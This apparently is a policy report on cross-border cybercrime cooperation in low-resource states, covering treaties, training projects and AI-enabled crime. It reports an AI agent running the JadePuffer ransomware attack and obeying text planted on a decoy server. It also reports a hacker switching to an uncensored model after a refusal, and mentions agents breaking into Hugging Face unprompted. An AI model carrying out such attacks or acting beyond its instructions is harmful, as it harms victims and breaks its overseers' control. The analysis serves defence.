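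Meetings may also help. INTERPOL's 2024 working group in Abuja brought together 150 people from 49 countries, and 15 countries held side meetings with companies about live cases. As with joint training, the main benefit is probably that participants learn whom to call, since calling someone you have met is likely to be quicker than writing to a shared inbox.

INTERPOL also recommends written procedures between police and response teams, a regional protocol for urgent information sharing, and liaison officers in a common hub. These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence yet on whether they speed anything up.

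INTERPOL could test all of these remedies cheaply during the next operation. It could add a harmless address of its own to the intelligence it sends each country, tell the police chiefs in advance that there will be a test, and time how long each national response team takes to report it back. If one country takes two hours and another takes three weeks, the desk would know where to send its five officers first.

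## Evidence across borders: training projects and two cybercrime treaties

A response team can block an intruder's address within minutes of receiving it, but a prosecutor may wait a year to learn who rented the server, because the company that has this information is usually abroad and only its own country's authorities can force it to answer. Governments have written two treaties to make this easier. The Budapest Convention is in force and comes with a large training programme, but only about 13 of Africa's 54 countries belong to it. At least 25 African countries have signed the newer United Nations convention, which is not yet in force because only three countries have ratified it.

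### From a frozen log to a court file

Suppose the police have traced the hospital's fake invoice to an email account at an American company. They need the internet address somebody logged in from, and they start with a preservation request.

Every member of the Budapest Convention must run a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests like this. The American contact point can get the company to keep the logs, and that preservation must last at least 60 days while the prosecutor prepares a formal request. The police don't see the logs at this stage. But if the message came through a company in a third country, the Americans must disclose enough to identify that company, so the police can send a preservation request there too. Police outside the convention can try INTERPOL's channel or write to the company themselves.

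The formal request then goes through mutual legal assistance:

1. The prosecutor describes the crime, the account and the evidence needed, and finds a translator if necessary.
2. The justice ministry, or whichever office handles foreign requests, checks the papers and sends them to its American counterpart.
3. American lawyers check the request against their own law. To get the contents of emails, they must show a judge probable cause.
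4. The company hands over the data, which goes back the way the request came.

Requests often fail at the third step because many states won't help if the conduct isn't a crime under their own law. Regis (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a Rwandan phishing investigation that needs evidence from Germany, which might refuse if it didn't criminalise the same preparatory acts. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention, under which Germany should consider whether its law criminalises the conduct, even if it calls the offence something else. That prevents some refusals, but Germany could still refuse if the conduct itself weren't a crime there.

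The best-known figures for how long countries take to answer requests for evidence date from 2013 and 2014. The committee of Budapest members, known as the T-CY, adopted an assessment of mutual legal assistance in 2014 and one of preservation in 2015, both listed in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries*. The 2014 assessment found that countries normally took six months to two years to answer requests. In 2013, an American presidential review group put the average for requests to the United States at about ten months. The process may have become faster since then, but police also need foreign data in far more cases.

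A direct request to the company can be much quicker. American law lets companies voluntarily give foreign police account details and login records, but not normally the contents of messages. The developer of a closed AI model can release account records on the same basis. Large companies take such requests through online portals and can answer within days, but they can also refuse. They tend to publish how many requests they grant, but not how long they take to answer.

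### A faster route, one ratification short

In 2021 the Council of Europe adopted a Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which would make direct requests depend less on a company's goodwill. A prosecutor could send an order for account details straight to a company in another member state. If the company didn't answer within 30 days, the prosecutor could ask the company's government to enforce the order. That government should then deliver the order within 45 days and give the company another 20 days to provide account details, or 45 days to provide traffic data (records of which machines communicated and when).

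| Route | What the prosecutor can get | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but the company keeps the data | Data protected for at least 60 days |
| Mutual legal assistance | Any evidence, including the contents of messages | Six months to two years, as measured in 2014 |
| Voluntary request to a company | Usually account details and login records | Up to the company |
| Second Protocol, through the company's government | Account details or traffic data | Target of 65 or 90 days |

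The protocol also provides for emergency requests, joint investigation teams and testimony by video, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. It needs five ratifications to take effect and has four, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. Another 48 states have signed without ratifying, including five in Africa: Cabo Verde, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco and Sierra Leone.

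A fifth ratification would bring the protocol into force but wouldn't help much with the hospital's case, because the protocol applies only between states that have ratified it. The United States signed in 2022 but hasn't ratified, and American companies hold a large share of the email and social media accounts that investigators ask about.

Costa Rica and Hungary will accept an order sent directly to a company only if a prosecutor, a judge or another independent authority issued or supervised it, according to Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, a Dutch government record. Each country also requires that its own prosecutors receive a copy of every order. These conditions protect customers from police officers who might misuse an order for personal reasons, but a small police unit will need a prosecutor who knows the procedure.

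### How the GLACY projects work

The Council of Europe's GLACY (Global Action on Cybercrime) projects teach prosecutors and police to use these channels. The European Union pays for most of the work, a Council of Europe office in Bucharest runs it, and INTERPOL handles the police side.

The first project began in 2013. The second, GLACY+, had €18.9 million for the eight years to February 2024 (Council of Europe, 2025). Its successor, GLACY-e, has €13.25 million until the end of 2028 (Council of Europe, 2026). Both budgets average about €2.4 million a year, which is much steadier funding than the British programmes had.

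The work usually starts with the law, because a judge can't order a telecom operator to freeze its logs unless national law allows it. A country also needs such powers before it can join the Budapest Convention. In 2025 GLACY-e supported reforms in eight countries, including Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria and Malawi, which had only just joined the project.

The project then trains police, prosecutors and judges. It prepares some of them to teach the course and tries to get the national police or judicial academy to adopt it. In 2025 Ghana, Brazil, Colombia and the Dominican Republic gained more national trainers. Staff also helped Sierra Leone and Fiji write standard procedures, and worked with the contact points in Benin, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire.

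Countries that are further along can become hubs and share what they have learned with their neighbours. This is a sensible way to stretch a small budget. A Ghanaian prosecutor who has persuaded an American lawyer to accept a request can explain to a Sierra Leonean prosecutor how to do it with similar resources. GLACY-e had at least eight hubs in 2025, but the office's account of that year covers the meetings and conferences they attended and includes no figure for how many people they trained in neighbouring countries.

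### Laws passed, people trained and cases solved

The Bucharest office reports supporting 294 activities in 2025 and attributes 89 of them to GLACY-e. The figures for its seven projects add up to 401, probably because the office counted joint events once in the total and once under each project that took part.

Its strongest numbers are about laws. By December 2025, 134 states had criminal offences largely in line with the Budapest Convention, up from 70 in 2013. The office presents this increase as a direct result of its work. Some of the increase must be, since the office's lawyers advised on many of the drafts, but other governments would have passed such laws anyway as more of their citizens went online. About 97% of UN members had reformed their cybercrime laws or were doing so, according to *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, an article by CADE,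 a civil society project on digital policy.

A law can contain every offence in the treaty and still be a bad law. Nigeria's 2015 cybercrime act covered hacking and fraud, but also had a vague cyberstalking offence that police used against journalists. Nigeria narrowed the offence in 2024, two years after a West African court ordered it to. A count of laws aligned with the treaty would have included the act both before and after the change.

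The training figures mostly measure attendance. For example, 75 people from 22 Asian countries, an average of between three and four per country, improved their incident response skills through an operation that GLACY-e supported. More than 350 people attended a forum on cybercrime in Kenya.

Only one of the GLACY-e results for 2025 comes close to a count of cases. In a joint operation in Asia, investigators reviewed more than 33,000 images and videos of child sexual abuse and identified cases involving 136 children and 70 suspects. This work is valuable, and police in several countries could follow it up, but the office doesn't say how many children were rescued or how many suspects were convicted. Those numbers may not have been known when it wrote the report.

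The office also says that audits and evaluations, including a 2024 audit by the Council of Europe's own oversight directorate, confirmed its risk management, internal controls and compliance with donors' contracts. This is good evidence that the office handles money properly, but not that trained prosecutors win more cases. The Council of Europe acknowledges that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or court decision.

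Tracking requests for evidence would be a much better measure. Each GLACY country could record when it sent a request abroad, when the answer came and whether a court used the evidence. If, for example, Ghana's median response time fell from 14 months to six after its prosecutors had trained, and response times didn't fall in countries still on the waiting list, that would be better evidence of the project's effect than a count of 89 activities.

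The committee that oversees the treaty has less secure funding. It depends on voluntary contributions to another project, Octopus, whose current funding will run out by January 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). The United States, an important donor to Octopus, paused its funding for six weeks in early 2025.

### What the two treaties require

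The United Nations convention overlaps heavily with the Budapest Convention. Members of either must make it a crime to break into a computer, intercept private data, damage data or systems, supply tools for doing so, commit fraud by computer or distribute child sexual abuse material. They must also give their police powers to preserve and seize data, and help one another with evidence. The UN convention adds offences such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. The Council of Europe notes that most of the UN convention's text comes from the Budapest Convention and two older UN treaties, on organised crime and corruption. The UN convention includes none of the advanced tools in the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol.

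Both treaties' rules on evidence cover much more than hacking. Budapest members can use their powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime, including rape or corruption, according to the Council of Europe's *T-CY confirms broad scope of powers for the collection of electronic evidence*. The UN convention requires states to help one another with evidence of the offences it lists and of any other "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

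| | Budapest Convention | Second Protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | 2022 | October 2025 |
| States that have joined fully | 82 | 4 | 3 |
| Number needed to take effect | In force since 2004 | 5 | 40 |
| African states that have joined fully | About 13 | None | None |
| African states that have only signed | 1 | 5 | At least 25 |

Papua New Guinea became the 82nd member of the Budapest Convention in May 2026, and another 13 states have invitations to join, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The African members are Benin, Cabo Verde, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Tunisia. Of these, only Rwanda and Sierra Leone are low-income countries. Kenya, Malawi and Mozambique received invitations in 2024.

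The UN convention could cover many more African countries. Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 22 African signatories up to June 2026, and a later Treaty Database entry adds Botswana, Gabon and Madagascar, which signed in September. Nineteen of these 25 countries aren't members of the Budapest Convention. They include Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Togo and Uganda, where a prosecutor may have no treaty to rely on when asking a distant country for evidence.

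But signing a treaty commits a state to very little. South Africa signed the Budapest Convention in 2001 and still hasn't ratified it. Soon after the Hanoi ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, expected the UN convention to reach 40 ratifications before long. More than a year later, the convention has 96 signatories and three ratifications, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). All three came between February and April 2026.

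The convention is likely to gain more members. The European Parliament has approved EU membership by 497 votes to 91 (HowTheyVote.eu, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Indonesia signed in September 2026, and Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urged it to ratify before cross-border syndicates outpace the law. But the United States hasn't signed, so even with 40 members, the convention would not oblige an American email company or the US government to answer a prosecutor in Togo.

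Many developing countries also hope that the convention will bring training and equipment. Its chapter on technical assistance only requires members to consider helping one another, according to their capacity, and guarantees no money. The Budapest Convention has no such chapter, but its members get far more help in practice because donors pay for the Bucharest office.

### The human rights dispute

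Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against the UN convention, and technology companies also criticised it. Heise online's *Unlimited Evidence Gathering* reports that opponents fear disproportionate surveillance that governments could use for repression.

Much of the argument is about the four-year rule, because a government can bring almost any offence within the convention by giving it a long enough sentence. Uganda, which has signed, punishes sex between people of the same sex with life imprisonment. If Uganda ratifies and the convention takes effect, its police could ask another member for a suspect's private messages.

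Members may refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime in their own country, if helping would harm their essential interests, or if they have substantial grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for their sex, race, religion or political opinions, among other things. But they don't have to refuse, and sexual orientation isn't on the list. Britain would almost certainly refuse the Ugandan request, but a country with a law like Uganda's might agree to help.

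The convention's defenders point to its safeguards, which require members to respect human rights when they apply it, keep their powers proportionate and provide for judicial or other independent review. Each member does this under its own law, though, so the protection is likely to be weakest in the countries where people need it most. The Council of Europe, which lobbied for these safeguards during the negotiations, says the text contains the minimum it wanted but that putting the safeguards into practice remains a challenge.

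Defenders can also say that the text could have been much worse. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia, which started the process, asked for offences such as extremism and discrediting the authorities but got a treaty on hacking and fraud. One reservation even narrows the law in a way that should protect researchers who find and report flaws. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the person got past security measures to obtain data or had some other dishonest or criminal intent.

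The Budapest Convention has some of the same weaknesses. Its evidence powers have no four-year minimum, and its safeguards also depend on national law. Its main protection is that a country outside the Council of Europe can join only if every existing member agrees. The UN convention is open to all countries, and Russia, Iran and North Korea have signed it. This openness is the best reason to worry about the UN convention, but also the best argument for it, because it lets in 19 African countries that aren't yet members of the Budapest Convention.

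Two repressive governments can already swap evidence about dissidents without a treaty, so the greater danger may be a request from one of them to a small, reasonably democratic state whose justice ministry has two lawyers for all foreign requests. The request might describe an exiled journalist as a fraud suspect. The lawyers would have to find out who the person was before refusing, and if they were busy, they could easily approve the request instead. Donors who train such offices to send requests should also teach them how to refuse them.

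### Whether the treaties cover crimes committed with AI

Most AI-enabled crime needs no new treaty offence. If a gang uses a language model to write a fake invoice and then encrypts a hospital's files, it has still committed fraud, broken into a computer and damaged data. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) argue in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the UN convention's offences are technology-neutral and that using AI doesn't automatically turn an act into a new kind of crime.

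A few crimes fit the treaties less neatly. The Budapest Convention's fraud offence covers causing a loss by manipulating data or interfering with a computer, but a scammer who uses a cloned voice on the phone deceives a person and may leave every computer working normally. The UN convention's fraud offence fits better because it explicitly includes deceiving a person through a computer system. The difference should matter little to a prosecutor gathering evidence under the Budapest Convention, because its investigative powers apply to any crime, including ordinary fraud.

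Fake sexual images are harder to fit under the treaties. Both can cover AI-made images of child abuse, but they let members exclude some material that shows no real child. In June 2026 the T-CY and the committee for the Council of Europe's child protection treaty adopted a joint statement on such images. In the headline of its announcement, the Council of Europe said that creating, altering and distributing them is a crime under its instruments. For images of adults, the UN convention's offence covers recordings that were private when made, so a wholly generated image may fall outside it. Qatar has opted out of this article and the convention's two articles on sexual offences against children. National laws also have gaps.

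Both treaties also require intent. A criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a bank has that intent. But if an agent breaks in without being told to, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, a prosecutor may not find anyone who intended the crime.

In December 2024 the Council of Europe's T-CY set up a group to study offences committed against and by means of AI systems and whether existing criminal law covers them, according to the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence*. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Working Group on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists experts from countries including Cabo Verde, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. By June 2026 the group had a draft, and the T-CY asked for the final study at its October meeting.

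China has proposed a protocol to the UN convention that would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. The protocol could also make advertising, payment and technical support companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI alongside extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. Fraud laws already cover scammers who use AI, and a government could easily use an offence like the one China proposes to prosecute satirists.

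The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone writes new offences. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol. Even if they agree on a text, they cannot adopt it until the convention has 60 members, and it now has three.

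## What criminals do with open-weight models

Governments would benefit from knowing which models criminals use before writing new offences for crimes committed with AI. Open-weight models can now do much of the work of breaking into a poorly defended network, but there is little public evidence that criminals use them. Most known cases involve closed models, partly because those cases are easier to find.

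### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what AI models can do, including how well they hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems.

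The models first attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The models then attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The models started inside the network, so the test left out the phishing email or stolen password that a criminal would need first.

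To measure the lag, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None given, but worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

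AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. But GLM-5.2's results matter more, because criminals can download whichever open-weight model is better.

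The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices for online use, where a company may keep records. To avoid this, a criminal would have to run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which would need hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

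The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A bank with analysts on duty overnight would be much harder to attack, but a provincial hospital with one technician is closer to the simulation, so the test may be more realistic for a low-resource state than for a rich one. AISI also has only a few simulated networks, so it treats their results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks.

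### Kimi K3 finishes the attack once

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that it later published the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

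With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate on this network could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But a criminal doesn't need a reliable model. If the rate were one in ten, a gang that got into 22 similar networks would have about a 90% chance of taking over at least one of them. The failed attempts would leave traces, but someone would have to be monitoring the networks to notice them.

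K3 did much worse at turning a known flaw into a working attack on modern software. The two agencies gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best closed models got as far as running arbitrary code for an average of 20 flaws, and K3 did so for none. A gang that wants a new way into fully updated software would therefore still do better with the best closed models.

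The agencies tested the closed models without the safeguards that the public versions have. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 may therefore be closer in usefulness to criminals to the public version of a closed model than the scores suggest.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found similar progress on a different test of long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Closed models solved some of its tasks in early 2026, and K3 has now solved some too. Irregular found that the best closed models were still clearly ahead, mostly because they could continue a long attack after setbacks.

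Measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in months can be misleading when closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that the 4-to-7-month figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The joint assessment of K3 gives no lag in months.

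### PromptLock was a university experiment

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Two days later, it learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. ESET found the files there and mistook them for the work of criminals, iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports.

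Ordinary ransomware arrives with its malicious code already written. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contains only plain-language instructions. A language model writes the code during the attack to suit the computer it is on. The sample ESET found used gpt-oss:20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, according to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*.

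Malware that uses a model to write its scripts could make some indicators of compromise less useful. A response team can't rely on the fingerprint of a malicious script if the model writes a different one on every computer. But the plain-language instructions to the model stay inside the program, so a team could search for those.

PromptLock is good evidence that open-weight models could write working parts of ransomware in 2025, but it isn't evidence of crime, because it had no victims and didn't work outside the laboratory. ESET (2025) now notes in its announcement that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but still calls it the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which may be why people still cite it as an attack.

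### How JadePuffer destroyed a database

The JadePuffer case is a much better example because it involved a real criminal. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes it as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator behind the agent JadePuffer.

The agent got in through a server running Langflow, free software for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallets, and made sure it could get back in later. It then used the server to reach its real target, a company database on another machine. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases. Crystal Morin of Sysdig said in *JADEPUFFER* (2026), on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast,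 that attacking and destroying the database took about 30 minutes.

Paying the ransom would have been useless, because the agent's program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Sysdig couldn't tell whether the operator controlled it.

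Several things convinced Sysdig that a model was doing the work. The agent's code was full of explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write in scripts they will use once. When one login failed, the agent wrote a correct 15-line fix 31 seconds later. The strongest evidence came from text Sysdig had planted on the Langflow server. The text described the location of a file or web page in ordinary sentences that a simple program couldn't interpret, and the agent went to that location.

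Since Sysdig could plant text on the Langflow server, the server was probably a decoy. If so, Sysdig would have had a very good record of the commands the agent sent, but a poorer view of the damage to the database. Sysdig hasn't named the victim. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* notes that most information about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig's research, so the case still needs an independent account.

### What the operator did

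Michael Clark, who wrote the Sysdig report, later explained in interviews that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and supplied a previously stolen database password. Some coverage, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, had described the attack as happening "without any human oversight", which was wrong. Сизов (2026) covers these interviews in Ukrainian in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*.

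The operator doesn't seem to have been very good at extortion. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel compares the operator to an amateur for encrypting data without keeping the key (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). But this apparent lack of skill is no reassurance about the danger to victims, since the operator still managed to destroy a company's database.

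Sysdig doesn't know which model ran the attack, because it couldn't see how the operator had set up the agent. The agent stole keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, and Clark's first comments seemed to suggest that the attack had used models from several of these companies. He then clarified that the agent had only stolen the keys, not run on them. The operator could have used an open-weight model, a paid account or somebody else's stolen key. JadePuffer is good evidence that criminals use AI agents, but it can't show that they use open-weight models.

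The same operator returned to the Langflow server within three weeks, with better tools. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes new ransomware that targets about 180 file types, including AI models and their training data. This time, the program stored the key in a form the operator could later unlock, so a victim who paid might have got the files back. Sysdig again saw no evidence of stolen data. It linked the two attacks mainly through the contact email in the ransom notes.

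In a newer case, attackers broke into a group of British schools in September 2026 and took financial data, according to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro* (Coker, 2026). *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's report for the security company Bitdefender, found signs that a human carried out some parts of the attack and an AI agent carried out others. It was the first attack of this kind that Bitdefender had investigated.

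### The case that criminals no longer need the best models

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the most advanced models. The main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used AI to hack at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS obtained a copy of his working files and found that he often gave the AI only vague requests and let it work out the technical steps.

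He used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks he could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. AISI's results make this plausible, but it is only a prediction about what he could do.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) claims that criminals have already shifted to running models on their own machines. Flashpoint, which sells information about criminal forums, used language-analysis software to search forum posts and private chat channels. It counted more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for crime.

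The 22 million posts could come from far fewer people, because sellers advertise the same product repeatedly, and Flashpoint describes heavy spamming on these channels. Forum posts are also a poor measure of private use, since someone who runs a model at home has less reason to post about it. Flashpoint gives no figure for how many criminals run their own models, so its main claim depends on its analysts' judgement.

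### The case that most still use commercial services

Walton disagrees in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. He says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models, which need more technical skill and computing power. He follows hacker forums where people compare models and trade advice. This is an expert's impression and he gives no count, but his reasoning is sensible, since someone who can't set up a database properly will probably also struggle to run a 753-billion-parameter model.

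Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected more direct evidence: logs of what criminals had typed into AI coding tools, which the tools had saved on the criminals' computers. Novices could make malicious programs that worked but had trouble improving them. One man built a tool for flooding websites with traffic and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but he understood little of the code and had to keep asking the model to fix it. Skilled operators got far more out of the same kinds of tools.

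The safeguards on commercial models seldom stopped the people in Cisco Talos's collection, which weakens one of the main reasons to switch to an open-weight model. When a model did refuse to help a Spanish-speaking hacker attack apps on the Telegram messaging service, he switched to an uncensored one. His agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Uncensored models are often altered open-weight models, but people can also rent access to them, so it is unclear whose machine this one ran on.

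Stolen accounts give criminals another reason to stay with commercial AI services. ZeroFox, which monitors criminal markets, reports a large trade in stolen access to these services in the first half of 2026. A criminal with a stolen key gets a better model than GLM-5.2 without needing expensive hardware, and someone else pays for the usage. ZeroFox had not yet seen anyone sell a complete kit for attacks by AI agents.

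SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware*, from December 2025, concludes that AI speeds up ransomware gangs without giving them new kinds of attack. For example, a Russian-speaking criminal may not recognise a stolen file called "Fatura" as a Turkish invoice, but a language model will identify it. Such help could make it easier to extort victims in countries whose languages few gangs speak. SentinelLABS expects the most capable gangs to shift to running models on their own machines, so it disagrees with Flashpoint mostly about how far that shift had gone.

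### Why the known cases favour closed models

SentinelLABS says that researchers know very little about how criminals use AI. Most of the information comes from companies that run closed models, and occasionally a victim finds traces of AI in an attack. Both sources are likely to miss a gang that runs its own model and keeps its computers secure. Cisco Talos's logs also came mainly from tools connected to commercial services.

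Suppose 100 gangs use closed models and another 100 run open-weight models themselves. If investigators find out about 20 of the first group but only two of the second, closed models will look ten times as popular even though the two are equally common. INTERPOL's 55% figure can't correct for this because it covers every kind of AI.

Walton is probably right for now, since commercial models are better, easier to use and often fail to stop criminals. But the evidence is too weak to say whether open-weight models account for 5% of AI-enabled hacking or 40%. The share may also differ between crimes. A small model on a laptop can write a convincing fake invoice, so a fraudster needs a commercial service less than someone planning a 32-step attack does.

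Almost everyone who supplies evidence on actual use also sells security products or services. Flashpoint advises organisations to obtain the sort of intelligence it sells, and Sysdig gets publicity from finding the first case of its kind. The calmer companies also want customers, and Expel's advice to concentrate on the basics suits its network monitoring business. AISI and CAISI sell nothing, but they tested the models' capabilities rather than criminals' use of them.

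### What the lag means for a team that takes years to build

Hountomey and colleagues cite an estimate that a national response team can take about five years to reach an advanced stage. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed models, then within a team's first year they will be able to do everything that closed models could do on the day it opened. Foreign aid can also be too slow to help in that time. Costa Rica, for example, waited a long time for its American aid package.

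AISI describes the lag as time when defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Most small national teams can't use the restricted ones, so they have to wait for published fixes and hope that owners install them. The lingering BadCandy infections in West Africa suggest that many owners there take longer than seven months to install fixes.

Criminals may take time to adopt a new model, which would give defenders longer than the lag alone. But nobody has measured this delay, and a government would be unwise to count on it. It also can't count on a dangerous model disappearing, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

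A country can fix old security problems within a few months. JadePuffer got into the Langflow server through a flaw the developers had fixed more than a year earlier, according to The Decoder. On the machine with the database, the agent exploited a flaw from 2021 and a default security key the owner had never changed. A hospital's only technician could install updates, change default passwords and take a database off the public internet without waiting for a donor.

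Backups matter even more if an attack takes 30 minutes. A team that works 40 hours a week is on duty less than a quarter of the time, so it will probably be off duty when an attack starts. Even during office hours, somebody would have to notice the alert, understand it and phone the victim within half an hour. A small team is therefore more likely to help by checking in advance that a hospital keeps a copy of its records where an intruder can't delete it.

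Warnings also take little work. ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* gave Thai organisations the main lessons and advised them to update Langflow and restrict outside access to important services. A five-person team could write a similar warning in an afternoon, then phone the owners of any Langflow servers it can find in its own country.

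## Investigating a crime committed with a locally run model

Police can catch people who commit crimes with an AI model even if the model's developer has no record of what they did. The best example so far is Operation Cumberland, in which police in about 20 countries acted against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in February 2025. The published evidence comes from seized devices, chat messages and payments. But nearly all of the countries involved are rich, and the same work would be much harder for a unit with one forensic workstation.

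### Operation Cumberland

A Danish man ran a website where people around the world paid for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Danish police led the investigation, and Europol, the EU's police agency, helped to coordinate it (Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce, *Operation Cumberland*, 2025). By the end of February, police had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 of them. They had also searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices (Janofsky, *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests*). They expected to make more arrests, and planned to send warning letters and knock on suspects' doors.

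Europol counted 19 countries, but the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* names 20: Denmark, 16 other European countries, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. None is in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Two of the 25 people arrested were Australians, aged 31 and 38, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025).

Bosnia and Herzegovina, an upper-middle-income country, was the closest to a low-resource state. A police cyber unit in Banja Luka received a lead from Europol, arrested one man and seized evidence. The man had used the Danish website, which took subscriptions through PayPal. The Council of Europe says identifying him required orders for account and payment data under the Budapest Convention, although it seems to have inferred this from the facts of the case. The unit was probably able to arrest him because the Danes and Europol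 had already done most of the work of finding him.

Police in Latin America have since joined a similar effort. They and European forces arrested 95 people between March and September 2026, according to INTERPOL's *95 arrested in operation targeting distribution of child sexual abuse material* (2026). Those operations concerned messaging apps and cryptocurrency, so they are evidence that poorer countries can take part in joint action, but weaker evidence that they can handle a seized AI model.

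### What the Danish courts decided

Two Danish judgments, published together as Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), very probably concern the man who ran the website. They don't mention Operation Cumberland, and they date his possession of the images to November 2023, whereas Europol said police arrested the main suspect in November 2024. But the court received the charges in November 2024, so Europol may have mixed up the dates.

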